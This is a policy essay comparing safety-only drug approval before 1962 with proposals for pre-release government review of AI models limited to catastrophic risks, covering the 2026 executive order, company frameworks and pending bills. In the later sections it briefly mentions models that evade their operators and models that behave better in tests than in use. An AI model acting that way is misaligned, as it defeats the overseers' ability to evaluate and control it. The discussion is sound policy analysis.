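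Mulligan notes that new drugs held their sales no better after 1962, when the FDA was certifying that they worked. This could mean that certification added little, or that steady sales are a poor sign of efficacy. The expert ratings do not have this problem, so Peltzman may well be right that few new chemical entities were worthless. But the FDA found that, under the safety-only rule, companies had been selling hundreds of products without adequate evidence that they worked. This counts against Peltzman's broader claim that market penalties had left a regulator little room for improvement.

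### How far the United States fell behind

Wardell compared the United States with Britain in nine areas of medicine from 1962 to March 1979. Three to four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as were available only in the United States. Of the drugs available in both countries, about twice as many had reached Britain first as had reached the United States first. The United States was the 41st country to approve lithium for mania and the 51st to approve rifampin for tuberculosis.

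Even drugs discovered in the United States began to reach British patients first. Grabowski and Vernon found that two-thirds of the American-discovered drugs introduced in Britain from 1960 to 1962 were already on sale in the United States. Of those introduced there from 1972 to 1974, about two-thirds reached the United States later or had not reached it at all.

An FDA official told Nelson's committee in 1973 that Americans were not missing any significant drug of proven safety and efficacy. But a drug counted as proven only if the FDA found the evidence good enough, so the claim was almost true by definition. The following year, Richard Crout, the head of the FDA's drug bureau, conceded that some of the missing drugs offered improvements. He said the standards set by American law made any lag in important drugs inevitable.

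Yet Britain had also required proof of efficacy since 1971, so the lag of the later 1970s cannot show the effect of only one country requiring it. At most, it shows the delay caused by applying the requirement more strictly or more slowly.

Tabarrok and Klein cite a study that put safety withdrawals at about 3 percent of approved drugs in the United States, 3 percent in Spain and 4 percent in Britain, although Spain and Britain approved more drugs. They conclude that American delay did not improve safety. The similar rates do suggest that any improvement was small, but they do not show how many patients each withdrawn drug harmed, or how many drugs that stayed on the market did not work.

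Tabarrok and Klein overstate how much approval times grew. They say that the average time from a company's request to begin human trials to the drug's approval was seven months before 1962 and about eight years in the late 1980s and 1990s. But companies did not have to file such a request before the 1962 law. The seven months covered only the FDA's review of a finished application, as Grabowski and Vernon make clear, while the eight years also include the clinical trials.

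Measured consistently, the average review rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. Drug development as a whole rose from about two years to between eight and ten by the early 1970s. Each grew about four- or fivefold, a serious increase but far less than the nearly fourteenfold one that Tabarrok and Klein's figures imply.

### Practolol and the other beta-blockers

Beta-blockers, which reduce strain on the heart, provide the best-known example of deaths from delay. Wardell estimated in 1979 that one of them, practolol, could save at least 10,000 American heart patients a year if doctors used it optimally. Tabarrok and Klein repeat the figure when discussing deaths from the drug lag.

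They do not mention there that practolol had already left clinical use in Britain in December 1975. In *An instructive example of a long-latency adverse drug reaction*, Mann (2007) links the withdrawal to a syndrome that included sclerosing peritonitis, scarring of the lining of the abdomen. In *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, Gieringer (1985) lists about 1,000 casualties and reports that the side effects became known only after 250,000 patient-years of use. He also notes that nobody submitted practolol to the FDA for approval, so the agency had not refused it.

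Wardell knew about the toxicity and thought the benefits far outweighed it. A trial found that practolol reduced deaths among heart attack survivors with damage to the front of the heart, but its investigators recommended a different beta-blocker because of the side effects. His figure of 10,000 is better read as a guess at how many lives beta-blockers as a class could save than as a count of people who died because the FDA kept practolol out.

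The case of timolol, another beta-blocker, is stronger. In November 1981 the FDA approved it for preventing second heart attacks, seven months after researchers published a successful trial. The agency estimated that this use could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. Gieringer calculates that timolol might have saved 4,000 to 5,800 people during those seven months. Counting from 1974, when there was already evidence that beta-blockers helped, he puts the number at 45,000 to 70,000.

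But propranolol, a similar drug, had been on sale in the United States since 1968, and doctors could have prescribed it off-label to the same patients. Gieringer acknowledges this in a footnote and says doctors are usually reluctant to prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. That reluctance is a problem for Tabarrok and Klein's argument from off-label prescribing, because if such prescribing had worked well for beta-blockers, far fewer people would have died as a result of the delay in approving timolol.

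### Gieringer's count of lives

Gieringer's most quoted estimate is that FDA delays caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths per decade, while the agency's stricter rules prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties. He began with diseases whose death rates fell between 1950 and 1977, and asked medical experts how much of the decline was due to drugs. He calculated from their answers that delaying all new drugs by one year would have caused 32,000 to 76,000 deaths per decade. The lower figure leaves out tuberculosis, because the main drugs against it came before 1950.

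He then multiplied these figures by the length of the delay. The FDA reportedly took between 8 and 19 months to approve important drugs. Eight months at the lower rate comes to about 21,000 lives, and 19 months at the higher rate to about 120,000.

This calculation treats the entire review as avoidable delay, although reviews had averaged seven months before 1962. Subtracting those seven months leaves 1 to 12 months, and the same arithmetic then gives roughly 2,700 to 76,000 lives. A comparison with foreign countries gives his estimate more support. Government auditors found that approval took 6 to 18 months less in four of the five countries they studied, which would imply about 16,000 to 114,000 lives.

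Gieringer also assumes that delaying a drug's approval by a year delays all of its benefits by a year. He admits that this may be wrong for the treatment of high blood pressure, which produced many of the gains. Doctors had had effective drugs for years, but in the early 1960s they were controlling the condition in only about 12 percent of patients. The share reached 45 percent or more after a public education campaign in the 1970s. Drugs approved before 1962 also account for most of the lives saved in his data. But his figures leave out nonfatal illness and drugs that companies never developed, so the law could have done more harm than he estimates.

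Gieringer's estimate of the benefits rests mainly on three drug disasters of the 1960s, all much worse abroad. The FDA actively prevented only the thalidomide disaster, and Frances Kelsey did that under the 1938 law. High-dose asthma inhalers killed about 3,500 children in Britain and elsewhere, but Gieringer doubts that testing before sale would have revealed the danger. The third drug, clioquinol, had been on the market for many years before it injured thousands of people in Japan.

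DES, a hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, is a better example of what an efficacy rule can prevent. It caused cancer in some of the women's daughters, and Gieringer says it would have failed the efficacy test introduced in 1962. He does not count patients who got worse because they took a useless drug instead of an effective one, which is the main harm an efficacy requirement is supposed to prevent. His comparison is therefore a rough case against slow approval, but it cannot show whether safety-only approval would save lives.

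### Approval times since 1992

The user fees that Congress introduced in 1992 reduced delay without removing the efficacy requirement. Drugs approved in 1976 had spent about six years in clinical testing and two and a half in FDA review. By 1996 to 1998, review took 1.4 years, but testing still took 5.9. Under the user-fee system, the FDA commits to deciding most applications within six to ten months, close to the average review time before 1962. By 1999, researchers were suggesting that the lag behind Europe might be disappearing. Wardell's comparisons are therefore a poor guide to what Americans would gain today from safety-only approval. Trials take up most of the remaining time, and it would reduce that time only if companies ran fewer or smaller trials before selling a drug.

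Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005) that faster reviews had saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000 years. But they relied on voluntary reports to the FDA from patients, doctors and companies, and these reports missed most of the harm from the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck sold from 1999 to 2004.

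Epidemiologists who studied patients in a California health plan estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks in the United States, 44 percent of them fatal. An FDA official dismissed the figure as the product of a model built on assumptions. If the estimate is right, patients lost more than 600,000 years of life to Vioxx alone, about twice the upper estimate of the years saved by faster reviews. A slower review might not have stopped Vioxx, so this does not prove that the user fees caused net harm, but it shows that one widely used drug can overturn such calculations, including Gieringer's.

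### Mulligan's return to Peltzman

Mulligan examines Peltzman's question using two more recent cases. The first is generic drugs, which are copies of medicines that have already passed efficacy trials. Approvals rose from 54 a month in the two years before May 2017 to 73 a month in the next two, after the FDA made competition a priority. Mulligan estimates that the growth of generic competition between 2012 and 2020 brought a net benefit equal to about one percent of a drug's revenue before its patent expired. This is good evidence that barriers to entry are expensive when doctors already know that a drug works, but it provides little evidence about the value of finding out whether a drug works.

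His second case is the Covid-19 vaccines. He assumes 500,000 American deaths a year, a vaccine that prevents 90 percent of them, and a value of $2.1 million for each life, a low figure because most victims were old or ill. A six-month delay would then cost about $470 billion. The government avoided much of the expected delay by speeding up approval and paying for mass production in advance, but Pfizer and Moderna still ran large efficacy trials.

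Mulligan adds that people who cannot get a drug often turn to untested substitutes. While Americans waited for Covid vaccines, for example, school districts closed classrooms and one adult in five skipped or delayed medical care for a serious problem. Tabarrok writes in *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, that economists rarely consider this harm. They should, although it is hard to know how many schools would have stayed open if vaccines had arrived sooner. The same harm arises whenever a regulator holds back a useful product, even if the regulator reviews only safety.

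## Should AI review before release cover only catastrophic risks?

In a rough AI equivalent of safety-only drug approval, a government agency or an approved outside body would test a powerful new model before its release for a short list of severe dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The agency could block the model only for those dangers. Buyers would decide whether it was accurate, useful or worth its price, as doctors before 1962 decided for themselves whether most new drugs worked.

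The comparison combines arguments that different people have made for different purposes. Tabarrok and Klein write about drugs. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks for a government veto limited to a few catastrophic risks. But he models this veto on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft.

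A review limited to catastrophic risks would also be much narrower than the 1938 rule, which let the FDA refuse a drug for any serious harm to the patient. The equivalent for drugs would be a law that let the FDA refuse only medicines that might start an epidemic. A model that gave bad legal advice or unfairly rejected job applicants would pass the AI review.

### What the US government does now

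In the spring of 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration might require advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. The main concern was hacking, because Anthropic had reported that AI models might now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Daniel Castro recounts in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that the White House chief of staff soon softened Hassett's position.

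The draft order was weaker than Hassett's comparison suggested. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that it would have given the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before launch, but only if companies agreed. President Trump still called off the signing on May 21, saying that the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. On June 2 he signed a revised version that cut the period to 30 days, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft.

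The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers only cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough to be covered. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defenses early. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

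The administration soon restricted a release anyway. When Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models in June, officials used export controls to bar foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using them. Anthropic found the ban too complex to enforce, so it shut the models down for everyone for several weeks. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model, reportedly at the White House's request. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the result a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme."

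The libertarian Cato Institute opposes FDA-style approval but considers this arrangement worse, because nobody outside the government knows what made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. The 1938 Act supports this complaint, since it gave companies a hearing and listed the grounds for refusal, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Cato wants Congress to pass a law with clear limits that apply "only to significant risks". This position is close to Amodei's on scope, but Cato does not endorse a power to block releases.

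### Rival proposals

Amodei argues that regulators often lack the information to make complicated tradeoffs, and that rules written too early tend to miss the real dangers. Until recently he supported only laws that made companies disclose their safety tests. He now thinks four risks are definite enough for binding rules: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He proposes that qualified outsiders test for these risks, and that the government be able to block or reverse a release if any of them is unacceptable.

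The rules proposed in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The company chose the four risks because the harm could be severe and difficult to reverse. The framework would leave state laws and lawsuits over other harms in place. The best argument for a narrow veto is that courts and regulators can often deal with ordinary harms after they appear, but it is too late to do so after a catastrophe.

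OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to undergo an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not veto a release. The developer would make the final decision and publish the findings and its response. F. M. Scherer suggested a similar approach for drugs.

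The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, draws the opposite lesson from the FDA. It argues that regulators have concentrated on risk and neglected whether AI systems work. Since every system may do some harm, a regulator needs evidence of its benefits to judge whether they outweigh the harm. The institute would therefore require developers to explain what problem a system addresses and how it benefits society, beyond profit and growth. Lynch and colleagues raise the same objection to approving drugs on safety alone.

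Others reject compulsory approval altogether. The newsletter essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites the beta-blocker delays and the lopsided blame that makes drug officials cautious. Its strongest point is that a general-purpose model has uses throughout the economy, including medical diagnosis and drug discovery, so delaying one could do more harm than delaying any single medicine. It adds that large companies can afford lawyers and long waits while startups cannot, and that requiring approval for a machine that produces speech may violate the First Amendment. Castro doubts that approval would achieve much, because foreign developers would keep publishing models that anyone can download.

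Limiting review to a short list of risks answers some of these objections. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt most startups, at least until they grew. Officials checking whether a model could help someone make bioweapons would also have less reason to judge the worth of its writing than officials assessing its benefits. But a short list does nothing about foreign models. A dangerous drug sold abroad mostly harms patients there, while hackers can use a dangerous model against computers anywhere.

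### Buyers and bystanders

Users can often judge an AI model much faster than doctors can judge a drug. A programmer can run a model's code the same afternoon and see whether it works, while doctors had no such quick check on encainide and flecainide. So for many uses, letting buyers judge quality makes more sense for AI than it did for medicine.

It works less well where mistakes are hard to see. An employer who screens applicants with AI never finds out how the rejected ones would have performed. AI Now also points out that the people most affected by a system are often not its users, because employers, banks and the police use AI on others. An employer may be satisfied with a tool that saves money even if it rejects good candidates.

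However, a general rule requiring proof of benefit would be hard to apply. A drug's label names a disease, which gives the FDA a specific claim to test. AI Now concedes that makers of general-purpose models rarely make such claims. In effect, every use of these models is off-label, without even the trial for a first use that an off-label drug has had. It would be more practical to demand proof from a company that sells a model for a particular task, such as screening applicants, because that company makes a testable claim.

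The case for a veto is stronger for catastrophic AI risks than for most drugs because catastrophic harm falls on people who never chose the product. A patient can discuss a drug's side effects with a doctor and decide to take the risk, but the victims of an engineered epidemic have no such choice. Split labels and voluntary certification, two of Tabarrok and Klein's other reforms, would not protect them. OpenAI's plan has the same weakness. A published warning helps buyers avoid a poor product, but a terrorist might choose a model because an evaluator had found it dangerous.

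This reasoning does not by itself limit the veto to catastrophes, since fraud and discrimination also hurt bystanders. Fatima Khan's commentary *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which shares its title with OpenAI's plan, lists fraud, discrimination, and loss of privacy and jobs among the harms the plan leaves out. She calls the narrow definition of safety defensible but convenient for the companies, because it moves the burden from them to the government. Limiting review to catastrophic risks is reasonable only if other laws deal with the harms it ignores.

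### Whether anyone can test for catastrophe

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine which conditions make drug approval workable, starting with the product. A drug is a particular molecule, and the experience of thousands of patients who take it can be pooled. But AI models change after release. A customer can train one further on new data or connect it to software that lets it act on its own, and either step may make it more dangerous. A regulator has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

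Drug reviewers also know most of what can go wrong. They have measured liver damage for decades, for example, and can estimate its probability from trials. Catastrophic AI risks have no comparable record. Developers rely partly on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to regulators' failure, before the 2008 financial crisis, to include a large enough fall in house prices in their stress tests. A model may also behave better in a test than in use.

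Finally, the regulator must know that the tests took place and be able to punish evasion. The FDA registers drugs before human trials, and hospitals, insurers and doctors help expose unapproved products. AI has few such institutions, and developers are reluctant to share information about their models. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, since training a leading model takes so much computing power that data centers could detect it, and drug regulation itself took most of a century to develop. But they warn that waiting to learn from experience is dangerous if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

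These difficulties weaken the drug analogy. Dropping the efficacy requirement for drugs would remove large and expensive trials. For AI, usefulness is often easier to test than catastrophic risk, so a review limited to catastrophic risks would keep the harder part. Khan agrees that fewer categories should make a review easier to run, but notes that two of those on OpenAI's list, loss of control and AI that improves itself, have no accepted measures. A narrow review might therefore save less time and money than the comparison with 1938 suggests, and passing it might be only weak evidence of safety.

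### When the same ability protects and endangers

Limiting review to danger is harder in cybersecurity, where a model's dangerous and useful abilities are largely the same. A model that finds flaws in software helps the software's owner repair them, but also helps criminals exploit them.

Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. If its developer releases it to everyone at once, attackers can try to exploit all 1,000 while the software's owners are still repairing them. If the owners get the model 30 days earlier and repair 800, attackers are left with 200. The model's capabilities are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from who used it first. A reviewer who could only approve or refuse the model would have to either expose the software to attack or withhold the tool needed to repair it.

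The June order gives defenders early access, which is the better course. But officials then have to estimate how much defenders will gain, so a review of cyber risk becomes partly a review of benefit. Before 1962, the FDA similarly considered whether the most dangerous drugs worked. Biology raises a similar problem, since knowledge that helps researchers develop a vaccine may also help someone make a weapon. The risk of losing control of a model is easier to separate from its benefits, because few customers would want a model that evades its operators.

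Görgen quotes David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, who predicted in the spring that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities within six months. If foreign models catch up that fast, delaying an American model leaves time to repair only some of the flaws.

### Dangers before release

A check at release misses whatever happens earlier. An abandoned drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but thieves can copy and use an unreleased AI model, as Carpenter and Ezell point out. Developers also use new models before selling them, so automated AI research, one of Amodei's four risks, can take place entirely inside the company.

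American drug law had a similar gap until Congress gave the FDA control over trials like those that had spread thalidomide. Anthropic proposes requiring developers to report every six months on the risks of their models, including riskier ones they use only internally. OpenAI proposes periodic outside assessments of internal use. Neither plan would require a company to get the government's permission before using a new model for its own research. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs, which would address the danger earlier but involve the government much more in private research.

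### What happens if the evaluator is late

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have a legal deadline for reviewing a model. If it missed the deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model "without penalty". This resembles approval by default under the 1938 Act, except that CAISI, unlike the FDA, could not block a release even if it finished its review on time.

A deadline prevents officials from blocking a product by doing nothing, which was a problem at the FDA after 1962. As Khan observes, though, the requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. The 1938 deadline covered many drugs that posed no special danger. But if Congress limits AI review to the gravest risks, it makes less sense to let a model through because an office was short of staff.

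One of Anthropic's options is a better compromise. In an emergency, the agency could restrict a model immediately, but the restriction would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Officials could stop a dangerous release, but they would still have to act and justify themselves.

### What a delay would cost

The newsletter essay puts the life of an AI model at 10 to 15 months. If a model sells for 12 months before a better one replaces it, a 30-day review takes up about 8 percent of that time and a 90-day review about 25 percent. For a drug with ten years of sales under patent, the equivalent delays are about ten months and two and a half years. By this measure, the 90-day period in the draft order would have been slightly worse for a developer than the 27-month average for drug reviews after 1967.

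Delaying an AI model would usually cause users a smaller loss than delaying a drug causes patients. Users can keep using older models while they wait, so they lose only the improvement, whereas a patient may have no other treatment. If every developer waits 30 days, each new model is released a month late, but so is its replacement, so it may sell for just as long. A developer loses more if its competitors do not have to wait, and less if the review runs alongside its own testing.

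Repeated reviews could cause more delay than the first one, because developers often update their models and a 30-day wait for every update would quickly add up. OpenAI therefore wants clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. Aviation is a discouraging precedent, since the FAA takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft, according to Castro.

### Whether a narrow mandate would stay narrow

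An AI disaster could widen a narrow mandate, much as the thalidomide scandal helped to pass the efficacy requirement. Congress could then adopt existing demands for proof of benefit, such as AI Now's. Anthropic says the list of risks "may need to be adjusted over time". Sacks worried that even voluntary reviews might become mandatory.

It would be sensible to let the list of covered risks grow somewhat, since nobody can name every catastrophic risk in advance. But an agency might add risks on its own authority or use the listed ones as a pretext. Anthropic suggests that the agency should act only on specified violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and never on its own judgment of the danger. The agency would also have to treat equally capable models alike. These limits would restrain officials, but they could not stop Congress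 from rewriting the law, as it did for drugs in 1962.

In December 2026, Congress is considering three main bills, all of which go beyond the June order. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes an earlier version that centered on catastrophic risk and set duties according to the developer's size.

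The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gained new capabilities, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against others. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), one of the bill's sponsors describes a "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That power would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months, longer than many models stay on the market.

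Meanwhile, a White House body called the SI Force is requiring leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.
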